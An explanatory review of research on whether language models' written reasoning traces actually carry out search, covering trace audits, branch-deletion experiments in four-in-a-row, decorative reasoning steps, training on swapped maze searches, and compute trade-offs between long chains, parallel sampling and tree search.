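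Pointers also helped the model read the solution from its own trace. In 71% of the Sokoban failures without pointers, the search found a route to the goal but the model then wrote down the wrong sequence of moves. With pointers, the figure was 45%. The experiment covers one small model, and the published margins of error reflect variation between test problems, not between training runs. Still, both formats record the same searches, so the difference is hard to explain except by the pointers.

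*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) instead lets the whole search be longer than the text the model has in view at any one time. Its 3-billion-parameter model learned a backtracking procedure for logical satisfiability, the problem of finding truth values that make a formula true. The model was trained on easy and medium formulas but also improved on harder ones, where much larger models with ordinary prompts scored close to chance.

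### Systematic and wandering exploration

The trained models above learned from searches that programs had written or from marked mistakes. General-purpose reasoning models mostly have to develop their own way of exploring. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, argue that they do it badly. They call an exploration systematic if it meets three conditions:

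- Validity: every step follows the rules of the problem.
- Effectiveness: the trace reaches at least one goal state.
- Necessity: every state contributes. If removing some set of states leaves a valid trace with as many goals and dead ends as before, those states were unnecessary.

A dead end is a state that is not a goal and leads to no unexplored states. Ruling out dead ends counts as useful work, so a systematic trace can contain failed attempts. Such a trace can be valid only if returning to an earlier state is an allowed step.

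The definition describes individual traces, not search procedures, and it differs from the usual meaning of "systematic". A model that happens to write 10 − 4, 13 − 9 and 4 × 6 straight away meets all three conditions without exploring any alternatives. An exhaustive search that proves 24 cannot be made from 1, 1, 1 and 1 fails the second condition, because there is no goal to reach.

Lu and colleagues had models solve eight kinds of computational problem in a prescribed format, so that a program could compare each step with the correct procedure. They found eight types of failure:

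| Class | Failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid exploration | Boundary violation | Using the same number twice in the 24 puzzle |
| Invalid exploration | Procedure omission | Stopping after only some of the permutations of a list |
| Invalid exploration | Incorrect backtracking | Resuming a list of permutations at the wrong branch, so that some appear twice or never |
| Unnecessary exploration | State revisitation | Trying 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 over and over |
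| Unnecessary exploration | Infinite self-loop | Repeating the same two attempts 90 times until the token limit |
| Evaluation error | State staleness | Merging a data point that an earlier step had already put in another cluster |
| Evaluation error | Execution error | Getting a division of large numbers wrong |
| Evaluation error | Unfaithful conclusion | Recalling only a few of many attempts when asked to list them all |

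Several of these errors break the assumptions that a search program's guarantee depends on. Boundary violations add illegal moves, omissions lose branches, and execution errors give moves the wrong results. Revisiting a state only wastes tokens, unless it uses up the budget.

The researchers asked six models to list every distinct permutation of a list with repeated elements, to see how failures grow with the size of a problem. The models ranged from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. As the number of permutations grew, each model found a smaller share of them, and the smaller models declined sooner. Finding every solution is much harder than finding one, so the decline does not show how often these models would fail an ordinary puzzle.

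### How omissions add up with depth

Lu and colleagues also give a formula for the cost of skipping branches. Suppose a solution requires d choices between two options, so that the tree has 2^d leaves, and m of these leaves are solutions. At each decision point, the model overlooks one of the two options with probability p, and q = 1 − p. The chance of finding at least one solution is then

P = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

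The term q^(d−1) is the probability that the path to one particular solution survives every decision. Raising its complement to the power m gives the probability that all m paths are lost. If q = 0.95 and there is one solution, success is 63% at depth 10 and 8% at depth 50. With ten solutions, it is over 99.9% at depth 10 and 57% at depth 50. On shallow problems with many solutions, then, a test would barely register the fault. (The exponential decline has the same form as the familiar argument about errors that compound from step to step.)

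The formula does not quite match its description. If the model overlooks one of two options at random, there is only a 50% chance that it misses the one leading to a given solution. With p = 0.05, the model therefore keeps that path at each decision with probability 0.975, not 0.95. A tree with 2^d leaves also has d decisions on each path, not the d − 1 used in the formula. With both corrections, the probability of finding a single solution is 0.975¹⁰, or 78%, at depth 10 and 0.975⁵⁰, or 28%, at depth 50. This probability still falls exponentially with depth, but much more slowly than under the original formula.

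Multiplying the chances of losing each of the m solutions assumes that the losses are independent, but solutions in a tree often share most of their path. If ten solutions lie in the same small branch, they might share their first 40 decisions. With q = 0.95, the model then keeps that branch with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%, so its chance of success is at most 13%, whereas the formula gives 57%. The formula can also underestimate the chance of success. Since the model drops only one option at each decision, it cannot lose two solutions at the same decision if they lie under different options.

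A third assumption, which matters more for real models, is that the budget exceeds d · 2^d steps, so that the model explores everything it does not overlook. At depth 50 that is more than 5 × 10¹⁶ steps, which no model can write. A search that deep must skip nearly all of the tree, so its success depends on whether the model tends to pick branches that contain solutions. A constant q cannot represent that tendency. The formula is a good reason not to generalise from shallow tests, but it cannot predict how a particular model will do at depth 50.

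### Newer audits

The models that Lu and colleagues tested date from early 2025, so their coverage results can't be assumed to hold for the leading models of late 2026. Methods for auditing traces have also improved. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) turns traces from logic puzzles into graphs that link each claim to the claims it depends on, then measures how much of each graph supports the final solution. Two traces of similar length can reach the same correct answer but score very differently on this measure. Longer traces mostly contained more checking, so token count was a poor guide to reasoning quality.

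Lu and colleagues had noticed that models drop promising lines of reasoning too early, but found this hard to define. *ARBOR* (2026) defines it as abandoning a hypothesis that can still lead to a correct solution, even if the model later returns to it. Its audit builds a tree of intermediate results from each trace and counts these cases separately from repeated derivations and unsupported conclusions. Applying this definition requires knowing which hypotheses can still succeed, which is feasible for puzzles but rarely for open mathematical problems.

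*TsuGO* (2026) reconstructs search trees from models' attempts at life-and-death problems in Go, where the player must save or capture a group of stones. It counts a switch from one candidate first move to another as a jump, and a jump to a candidate the model has already considered as backtracking. Closed models remain difficult to audit. When developers release only summaries of a model's reasoning, the tree describes the summary, and its size is not comparable with that of a tree from a full trace. Even a full trace records only the branches a model wrote down, so *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) also examines whether those branches affect the model's final move.

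## Whether the written search decides the answer

A trace that has the form of a search may not have produced the answer, because the model might have given the same answer without writing anything. If the text did affect the answer, the effect may have come from a small part of it, such as naming the options, rather than from the long lines of moves and replies that follow.

Reading traces can settle only whether they have the form of a search. To learn whether a trace affects the answer, and whether the deeper parts of the search affect it, researchers have to change the trace, or the training behind it, and see whether the answers change.

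### What the shape of a trace predicts

*ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) converts a trace into a tree of partial solutions and records the order in which the model visits them. It labels each transition as a calculation, a check or a return to an earlier point. Asked to make 24 from 3, 11, 11 and 12, three models all answered (3 − 11 ÷ 11) × 12. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped after writing the answer, Grok 3 Mini Beta went on to check it, and DeepSeek-R1 first tried combinations that began with 11 + 11, one of which came to 26.

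Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro converted the traces into trees. People who inspected its output for a set of competition problems judged about 80% of the conversions correct, so averages over many traces are more reliable than any single tree.

On the 24 puzzle, Zeng and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with standard models from the same developers. About the same share of attempts succeeded in both groups. The reasoning models reached the right answer more often because they made more attempts per trace, and more varied ones. Zeng and colleagues measured variety by jump distance, the average number of edges in the search tree between one attempted solution and the next. Two attempts are two edges apart if they differ only in the last of three operations, and six apart if they diverge at the first.

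Jump distance also helped to choose among answers. With three sampled answers per puzzle, QwQ-32B scored 76% by majority vote and 82% when the researchers took the answer whose trace had the longest jumps. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a smaller model from Microsoft, scored 77% and 84%. The form of a trace therefore helps predict whether its answer is right, at least in a puzzle that rewards trying many things. But this correlation across finished traces cannot show that the exploration produced the answer.

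### Depth and breadth in four-in-a-row

The claim about depth is easier to test in a board game, where each deeper position is an explicit prediction of a move or a reply. In four-in-a-row, two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a 4-by-9 board, and the first to line up four pieces wins. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* reports a tournament of 27 models, counting different effort settings separately, in which every pair played four games. The analysis covers 9,696 traces from the 14 models with readable traces. Most of the 14 are large reasoning models from 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, though a few are ordinary chat models.

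GPT-5 extracted a tree from each trace, with the model's candidate moves at depth 1, the opponent's replies at depth 2, and so on. A person also transcribed 140 of the traces. GPT-5's trees matched the person's exactly in 75% of these, and the rest typically differed by a single position.

The trees were shallow. Their average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies (single moves by one player) across models, with a mean of 1.78. Earlier work estimated that human players of the same game search 4 to 6 plies deep, with experts looking further ahead. The comparison is loose because the human figures come from fitting a model of search to the moves people chose, whereas the figures for language models come from what they wrote, and a language model may do some lookahead without writing it down.

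Models that wrote larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, also won more at high effort than at medium effort with the same weights. The researchers regard this comparison as causal evidence that search improves play, but raising the effort may lengthen everything in a trace, including passages where the model only reads the board. They then predicted win rate from depth and breadth (the number of first moves a model considers) together. Breadth was a clear predictor (p = 0.0025), but depth was not (p = 0.82). With only 14 models, and with depth and breadth correlated, this regression could easily miss a modest contribution from depth.

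Stronger evidence comes from individual moves. The researchers looked for the rule that best predicts a model's move from the search tree the model wrote. Every rule scored positions with the same formula, a weighted sum of features such as two or three pieces in a row, with the weights fitted to the model's choices. A full-tree rule scored the positions at the ends of the branches and passed the values up by minimax, while a myopic rule scored only the board right after each candidate move.

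Suppose the board scores 5 after move A and 4 after move B, but the opponent's best reply brings A down to 1 and B down to 3. The full-tree rule favours B, and the myopic rule favours A.

The myopic rule fitted better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. On turns where the two rules disagreed, the myopic rule predicted the move correctly 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. In a mixed rule that could give deeper positions any weight between 0 and 1, the fitted weight was near zero for every model. In published work on human players, the full-tree rule predicted moves better.

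The result mostly held under a more general scoring formula that made no assumption about which patterns matter. With that formula, the weight on deeper positions was zero for ten models but between 0.21 and 0.44 for the other three (DeepSeek-V3.2 and the two settings of GPT-OSS-120B). Those three may make some use of depth.

A player that is myopic in this sense can still see threats. Three opposing pieces in a row are visible on the board without any lookahead, and models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more often. The shallow score therefore already includes some of what a deeper search would find.

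### Deleting branches from a trace

A rule can predict a model's moves without describing what causes them, so the researchers also edited the reasoning traces of three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph by its role and by the candidate move it belonged to. The researchers deleted some paragraphs, gave the rest back to the model that wrote them as its own finished reasoning, and had it choose a move immediately. In every version, they deleted the paragraphs that announced the decision. Deleting only those paragraphs changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns.

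The table gives the percentage of turns in which the move changed, for each of the three models in turn.

| What the researchers did | Branch of the chosen move | Largest other branch |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted the whole branch | 32.0, 38.8, 60.2 | 1.2, 0.0, 0.4 |
| Then restored paragraphs that mention only the model's own first move | 4.1, 2.5, 4.5 | 2.1, 0.0, 1.7 |
| Then also restored paragraphs that mention only the opponent's reply | 3.7, 2.1, 2.4 | 1.7, 0.0, 1.7 |

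The trace affects the move, and the effect depends heavily on which part the researchers delete. But in 40% to 68% of turns, the model chose the same move even after they deleted that move's whole branch, presumably by using the board and the remaining text. In the other turns, restoring the shallow paragraphs was nearly enough to bring back the original choice. Also restoring the deeper ones lowered the rate of changed moves by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

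This doesn't rule out that the deep analysis influenced the choice earlier. A model might work through several replies and then write "so the centre square is strong". That sentence counts as shallow because it names only a first move, but its verdict may depend on the deeper lines before it, and deleting those lines afterwards cannot undo their effect. The experiment shows that the model doesn't need to reread the deep analysis when it picks its move. The fitted rules are better evidence that the analysis had little influence to begin with. The restored paragraphs also put the move back on the list of options, which alone may explain part of their effect.

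The researchers suggest several reasons for the myopia. Attention may fail to pass values back through a long text, or the models may have learned shortcuts instead of minimax. Ignoring deep positions could even be sensible if a model's predictions become unreliable a few moves ahead. Such unreliability is plausible, given how often models lose track of states in other written searches.

All of this evidence comes from four-in-a-row, where the answer is a single first move and deeper positions matter only for evaluating that move. The answer to a 24 puzzle is the whole sequence of operations, so a model has to work out the deeper steps somewhere, either in its written reasoning or internally.

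### Steps with little effect on the answer

In mathematics, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the effect of one step at a time. They took a trace up to a given step, slightly changed the numbers in that step, and made the model answer immediately. They then compared how probable the model's original answer was with and without the change. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with altered numbers in those too, because intact earlier steps can make up for a damaged one. The "True-Thinking Score" of a step s is

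TTS(s) = ½ (|N| + |S|)

where N is the difference in probability with the earlier steps intact, and S is the difference with the earlier steps altered. If changing a step lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.94 in the intact trace and from 0.60 to 0.20 in the altered one, the score is (0.01 + 0.40)/2 = 0.205.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On the MATH problems, decorative steps made up nearly 60% of the trace for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B, all recent open-weight models. Some self-checks were decorative too. In one example, the trace contained a correct check, but the model still gave the wrong answer implied by the altered steps before that check.

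A step can also score close to zero because it matters only through later steps, and the model must answer before writing them. In calculating 7 × 26, "7 × 2 = 14" might barely improve an immediate guess at the product, even though the rest of the calculation uses it. Later steps did score higher on average, as one would expect if this happens often.

Deleting steps gives a partial check on the scores. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. The remaining steps may already contain the results of the deleted ones, so a better test is whether a model can learn not to write the low-scoring steps at all. A smaller Nemotron model did learn to leave out much of what it had been writing. After fine-tuning on 300 pruned traces, it still scored 88% on MATH and used 488 tokens per problem instead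 of 732, a reduction of one third (Zhao and colleagues describe it as 66%).

They also found a direction in the models' activations that influences whether a model uses a written step. When a model had ignored its own correct self-check, adding this direction at the check's tokens recovered the right answer in up to 51% of cases. The check's text was the same with and without the added direction, so its wording alone does not determine whether it affects the answer.

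### Searches of the wrong maze

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University intervened in training instead. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find routes through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a written search and a correct route. The searches came from A*, an algorithm that always continues from the position with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance left. For comparison, they shuffled the searches so that each maze came with another maze's search. They also trained a model on mazes and routes alone.

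The table gives the percentage of correct routes. All models trained on mazes without loops. The new model had 380 million parameters and trained on 500,000 examples, while Qwen3-8B, which had been pretrained on ordinary text, trained on 50,000.

| Training data | New model: same type | New model: long corridors | New model: caves | Qwen3-8B: same type | Qwen3-8B: long corridors | Qwen3-8B: caves |
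|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Correct searches | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Swapped searches | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

Training the new model on searches of the wrong maze worked about as well as training it on searches of the right one, and either worked far better than training it without searches. After training on searches of the wrong maze, the model never wrote a valid search of the maze it was given. A written search can therefore raise accuracy even if it isn't a search of the problem being solved.

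The Qwen3-8B results don't support the same conclusion. Training on swapped searches worked slightly worse than training on routes alone for two of these maze types and much worse for the third, while training on correct searches raised accuracy on long corridors from 78.2% to 99.3%. Valmeekam and colleagues call the results largely consistent with the earlier ones and point to the large gain from fine-tuning, before which Qwen3-8B solved 1.3% of mazes of the training type. But training on routes alone produces that gain too. They also note that Qwen3-8B may have seen maze problems in pretraining, which would leave little room for any trace to improve accuracy on the easier types.

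Accuracy dips when the training set mixes correct and swapped searches. *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), from the same group, also presents this result. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistent traces matter more than correct ones. Another possible explanation is that a model trained on a mixture cannot learn whether to rely on its trace.

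Training on correct searches did not guarantee that the model would write valid ones. On mazes with randomly placed walls, 19% of its correct routes followed an invalid search. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but it also raised the share of correct routes that followed an invalid search to 57%. A single illegal operation in thousands of tokens makes a search invalid, so an invalid search can still be mostly right. Still, one would expect this increase from training that rewards answers without checking the steps.

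Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that researchers at New York University found in 2024 that even strings of dots, which have no content, could work in place of a readable chain of thought. William Merrill, who took part in that work and proved some of the main theorems on what written steps add, told the magazine that nothing guarantees that a chain of thought is meaningful.

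Those theorems also suggest that dots, like a longer prompt, let a model do more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence, because the dots are the same whatever the problem. The same should hold for a trace unrelated to the problem. The content of the trace should therefore matter in a task such as He and colleagues' long series of shuffles.

### Changing course without words

Some models can revise an answer without writing any text. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn, a looped transformer with 3.5 billion parameters. It was trained with varying numbers of passes through its repeated layers, so Cui and Ye could read off the answer it would give after each pass. They gave it 260 four-option questions in 25 different orders and ran it for 30 passes. On a question about classifying starfish, the model first favoured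 "fish" and then settled on "echinoderm".

Cui and Ye say a model backtracks when one option leads for at least three passes in a row, but a different option later does the same and becomes the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases. In 72% of these reversals, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, and in 52% it ended on the right answer. The model's probabilities took 54% more passes to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated.

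Accuracy was 34% higher in cases with backtracking, and Cui and Ye conclude that revising made the model more accurate. The comparison can't establish that, because cases with and without backtracking may differ in other ways. "Backtracking" here also means only that the model changed its preference among four given options. There is no evidence that it went back to an earlier state to try another branch, as in tree search.

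A model can evidently revise its answer without writing "wait". In an ordinary reasoning model, a written reversal might cause the change of answer or record one that has already happened inside the network. Cui and Ye lean towards the second possibility and suggest that an unfaithful chain of thought may be an incomplete account of a real internal search. Their evidence comes from one small model that writes no chain of thought, so it cannot show which happens in models that write one.

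### Approximate retrieval or human-like reasoning

Kambhampati's explanation for the experiments is what he calls "approximate retrieval", a process somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, a model has absorbed a vast number of written solutions, and the tokens of a trace make it more likely to produce a suitable continuation. He compares this to mumbling words to jog one's memory. Related words may help, but they needn't form an argument. Valmeekam and colleagues express the idea as an inequality:

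P(LLM(T + A) solves T) > P(LLM(T) solves T)

Here T is the task, A is the added text and LLM(·) is the model's output. The inequality can hold even if A makes no sense to a reader. Kambhampati does not deny that the models solve hard problems, but he objects to treating the trace as the explanation, partly because he thinks describing its reasoning step by step is harder for a language model than guessing the solution.

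After an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a well-known open problem in mathematics, in May 2026, OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would". He added that people don't use Lean, a program that checks proofs, when they reason. The result gives his view some support, since a model cannot simply retrieve the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. Kambhampati's account can also explain the result, because it allows a model to combine familiar steps into something new, but this flexibility makes the account hard to refute.

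Neither account predicts the experiments well. If a trace only jogged the model's memory, it would be surprising that deleting one branch changed up to 60% of moves in four-in-a-row while deleting another changed almost none. Once pretrained, the models also needed correct searches, rather than swapped ones, to do well on the long corridors. But skilled human players act on their lookahead, and the language models mostly did not. "Like a human" is also an imprecise prediction, because people too give reasons that had little to do with their decisions.

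The two men are also mostly talking about different models. Kambhampati's group trained small models whose every step it could check, while Bubeck means the strongest models, whose raw traces OpenAI does not publish. He noted that anyone can read the released chain of thought for the unit distance proof, but Quanta Magazine reports that it is a rewritten summary that two human experts produced with Codex, another OpenAI model. Outside researchers cannot delete a branch from a summary and rerun the model, so for now only the developers can repeat the deletion experiment on the strongest models.

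## What the same compute buys in one long chain, many samples or an outside search

There are three main ways to use a fixed amount of computation on a hard question. The model can write one long chain of thought, it can answer many times independently, or an outside program can build a tree from steps that the model proposes. A long chain helps only if the model notices its own errors, because nothing else will make it backtrack. Parallel sampling needs a way to choose among the answers, such as a majority vote or a test of each one. An outside search has to score unfinished work, because it decides which branches to extend before any of them reaches an answer.

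Equal numbers of tokens do not mean equal computation, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, estimate the operations needed to generate N sequences of T tokens each as

N · L · (F · T + d · T(T + 1)/2)

where L is the number of layers, d is the width of the model's internal representation, and F is the part of a layer's cost per token that doesn't depend on length. For their model with 17 million parameters, one chain of 4,096 tokens costs about as much as 23 samples of 256 tokens, or 5,888 tokens in all.

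The same amount of compute can take more or less time. Independent samples can run in parallel, but the steps of a chain have to run in sequence. Outside searches involve a similar trade-off. According to *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026), Monte Carlo tree search wastes less computation than beam search because earlier results guide later ones, but beam search finishes sooner because it extends its branches in parallel.

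### Training on searches or on solutions

In Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown experiment, the search-trained model did better but also wrote more. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison at equal compute and added Sudoku. For each game, they trained small transformers from scratch. The backtracking model learned from written depth-first searches, and the direct-solution model from the same traces cut down to the successful line.

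At test time, the backtracking model wrote one chain of up to 4,096 tokens. The direct-solution model sampled many short answers and succeeded if any was correct. This scoring assumes a perfect checker, which is easy to write for both games.

| | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Four numbers and a target | About 20 of 81 cells filled in |
| Depth of the search | 3 moves | 50 to 60 cells |
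| Share solved by the training search | 57% | 98% |
| Better model at equal compute | Direct-solution | Backtracking |

The direct-solution model won at every budget on Countdown. The backtracking model won on Sudoku, though its lead shrank as the budget grew.

Qin and colleagues found that the Countdown backtracking model had copied the inefficiency of its training searches and tended to make many mistakes on the same problems where those searches did. The direct-solution model needed fewer than ten samples for most of the problems it solved, so it had probably learned to pick promising operations without writing out the alternatives. Enlarging the network from 3 million to 144 million parameters didn't help the backtracking model on Countdown, where it was already close to the training search's 57%. On Sudoku, where the training search solved nearly every puzzle, larger networks did better.

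The Countdown traces were also longer than they needed to be. When Qin and colleagues left one intermediate step out of the training searches, the backtracking model did about as well as the direct-solution model. It solved 124 of 200 test problems at full length, compared with 102 for the original. (They describe the 124 as a superset of the 102, but by their own count it missed 19 of them.)

They attribute the opposite results mainly to the depth of the search. To test this, they made Countdown deeper by joining two problems, so that the player had to reach an intermediate target first. The direct-solution model's lead shrank, and at some budgets the backtracking model overtook it. They also made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells, which reduced the backtracking model's lead in networks of 38 million parameters but gave unclear results for 17 million. Depth therefore seems to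 matter, but the training searches also differed in quality between the games, which may explain part of the contrast.

The Countdown result also depends on the perfect check. When the direct-solution model chose by majority vote, it did about as well as with a single sample. Even after reinforcement learning improved the model, it solved only 82 of the 200 problems with a single sample. Without the check, the backtracking model, which solved 102, would therefore have done better. Majority voting suits Countdown badly, though, because a problem can have several correct solutions, which split the vote.

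Reinforcement learning changed the comparison when Qin and colleagues trained both Countdown models further with GRPO on the same problems. The backtracking model's accuracy at full length rose to nearly 70%, well above the 57% of the search it had learned from, and its mistakes no longer followed the same pattern. The direct-solution model had reached about the same accuracy with many samples before GRPO. After GRPO, it was much better at answering in one try, but its samples were so similar that drawing more added little.

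### When many short chains cannot replace a long one

For some problems, there are theoretical reasons to prefer one long chain. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, study a graph made of two disconnected halves. The model gets a starting node and one target node in each half, and has to identify which target is connected to the start, so a random guess is right half the time.

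Their first theorem compares one chain, whose length can grow polynomially with the size of the graph, with a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length. The long chain can carry out a breadth-first search. A transformer that writes only a constant number of tokens stays within the class TC⁰, and so does a vote over many such chains. If TC⁰ does not contain every problem solvable with logarithmic memory, as theorists widely believe, the vote does barely better than a coin toss on large graphs.

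The theorem doesn't cover chains of intermediate length, so Mirtaheri and colleagues analyse them by assuming that each step of a chain can look up the neighbours of only one node. Suppose each half of the graph is a single path of L edges, with the start and the targets at the ends. Then L − 1 look-ups are enough to find the answer, but with (L − 2)/2 or fewer the accuracy is exactly one half. Voting over more samples doesn't help in that case, because each answer is a random guess. They acknowledge that the look-up assumption lacks a direct theoretical justification. A real transformer may be able to follow several edges in one pass.

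In their experiments, each half was a series of intersections joined by short and long routes, with dead ends branching off. A model trained only on shortest paths apparently could not tell the routes apart in advance, so it had to guess. With d intersections, the chance of guessing the shortest path throughout is

1 / (3 · 4^(d−1))

For d = 5, a single sample has a 1 in 768 chance of success, so a 90% chance of at least one success takes about 1,770 samples. For d = 10, the same chance takes about 1.8 million. The length of a chain that can backtrack only needs to grow in proportion to d. On graphs with d = 5, a four-layer transformer trained on depth-first searches found a valid route every time, whereas one trained on shortest paths never did.

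The exponential advantage of a long chain is over chains too short for the problem, so it doesn't follow that lengthening an adequate chain is better than drawing a second sample. Mirtaheri and colleagues also tested three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3-32B. The models needed roughly a thousand tokens to do better than chance, partly because they began by describing their approach. Once the chains were long enough, drawing more samples could raise accuracy with less compute than lengthening the chains further.

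A chain that continues after a failed attempt also has the failure in its context. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) analyses when continuing is better than starting afresh. It assumes that the model's probability of extending a partial solution correctly never falls below some minimum. This assumption is mild in theory, because the results depend only on the logarithm of that probability. In practice, though, an earlier answer can make a model more likely to repeat it.

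### Longer chains and repeated answers

Experiments on larger models seem to disagree about whether sequential or parallel computation is better, but they test different sequential methods. *L1* (2025) trains models to control the length of their reasoning, and found that a longer chain almost always beat a majority vote at the same number of tokens. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) found that parallel sampling was better at equal tokens for QwQ and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but its sequential method was to have the model revise a finished answer up to 40 times. Most of the evidence against sequential methods concerns revision rather than longer thinking before answering.

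DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), compares R1 with GPT-4o, which was not trained to reason at length. On competition problems from 2024, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens, and a vote over 16 of its answers barely helped, although it used more tokens in total than R1. The two models were trained differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a long chain. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) avoids this problem by testing a single model, Gemma 3 12B, on tasks that require many steps in sequence. Writing a chain of thought helped far more than using the same number of tokens for a vote over direct answers.

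Taking a majority vote over parallel samples also raised R1's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, from 79.8% to 86.7%. At least one of 64 samples was correct on 90.0% of the problems. A long chain can still get stuck on a wrong approach, and a new sample lets the model start again.

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) examines why revision does worse. The study tested Qwen3, models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 on competition mathematics and programming. For the same number of solutions, independent answers did better than answers the model wrote after seeing its earlier ones. Voting was not the main reason, because the gap remained when both methods chose the final answer in the same way, and it persisted or widened with a perfect verifier. Longer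 input was not the main reason either, since adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the programming problems almost unchanged.

Gu and colleagues attribute most of the gap to a lack of exploration. Revised solutions resembled each other more than independent ones did, and some repeated the previous solution word for word. Models also wrote much shorter reasoning when given an earlier answer, sometimes averaging fewer than 2,000 tokens. The comparison therefore matched the number of solutions but not the compute, and revision may have done worse partly because it used less compute.

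*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, September 2026) measures how often revision gets stuck. It defines an attractor as a set of answers that revision tends to enter and is then unlikely to leave. It tests three revision methods with GPT-OSS-120B and two smaller open-weight models on mathematics and reasoning games. On average, 53.8% of runs entered an attractor within their first four rounds.

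When they switched at random between the three models, fewer runs got stuck, and revision found correct answers to more problems than the same number of independent samples, by 3.3 percentage points. Rance and colleagues report similar results at equal cost. But a problem counted as solved if a correct answer appeared at any stage, even if a later revision replaced it. Random switching lowered the accuracy of the final answer, because the models also moved away from correct answers. A schedule that balanced switching with use of the strongest model alone had a final accuracy 2.2 points higher on olympiad problems than using only that model.

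Neither study settles the question for the strongest current models, because Gu and colleagues finished theirs before September 2025 and Rance and colleagues did not test frontier models.

### The dispute over o1

Outside searches are even harder to compare at equal compute. Wei and colleagues consider it infeasible to compare the published methods fairly, because many papers omit the verifier's compute and their budgets are not standardised. *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (2026) reports that its search, run with ordinary models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, beat a vote over answers from a reasoning model with 120 billion. Because compute was not matched, this doesn't show that search was more efficient. The paper also reports that step-by-step search was difficult to apply to reasoning models, which tend to sketch the whole argument before they write out the steps.

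When OpenAI released o1, many people thought it might run such a search. Noam Brown's work on search at the company and reports of a secret project called Q* had encouraged this idea. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, at first guessed that OpenAI rewarded individual steps in training and that o1 used a verifier to choose among possible next steps when it answered.

In late 2024 he argued the opposite in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*. He thought reinforcement learning on single chains could be enough, because training already explores many chains and reinforces the successful ones. In his own work on a model called Tulu 3, long training that rewarded only outcomes had produced repeated phrases such as "wait, let me check that". He still expected OpenAI to use language models to find and repair errors in some failed chains.

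The main evidence for search was OpenAI's chart of accuracy rising with test-time compute, which suggested that the company could control how much compute o1 used. A search program could do this by exploring more branches. Lambert pointed out that OpenAI could have drawn the chart without this control, by sampling many answers to each question and grouping them by length. Each group would need enough answers to every question. Otherwise the chart would mostly compare easy questions with hard ones, since models write more on hard ones. R1, for example, used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

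DeepSeek's report soon showed that single chains could be enough. R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME after training that rewarded only correct answers and the required format. The full R1 reached 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for o1. This supports Lambert's argument that o1 did not need tree search, but it doesn't show how OpenAI built o1. As one of Lambert's readers noted, OpenAI could have run a search during training and rewritten the results as single chains for o1 to imitate.

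DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search early in the development of R1 but gave it up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons. The number of possible continuations in text is exponentially larger than in chess. DeepSeek capped how far the search could extend each node, which kept it manageable but could leave the model stuck in a local optimum. The search also needed a value model to judge partial solutions, which was hard to train. DeepSeek therefore could not get the model to improve through its own searches the way AlphaZero had.

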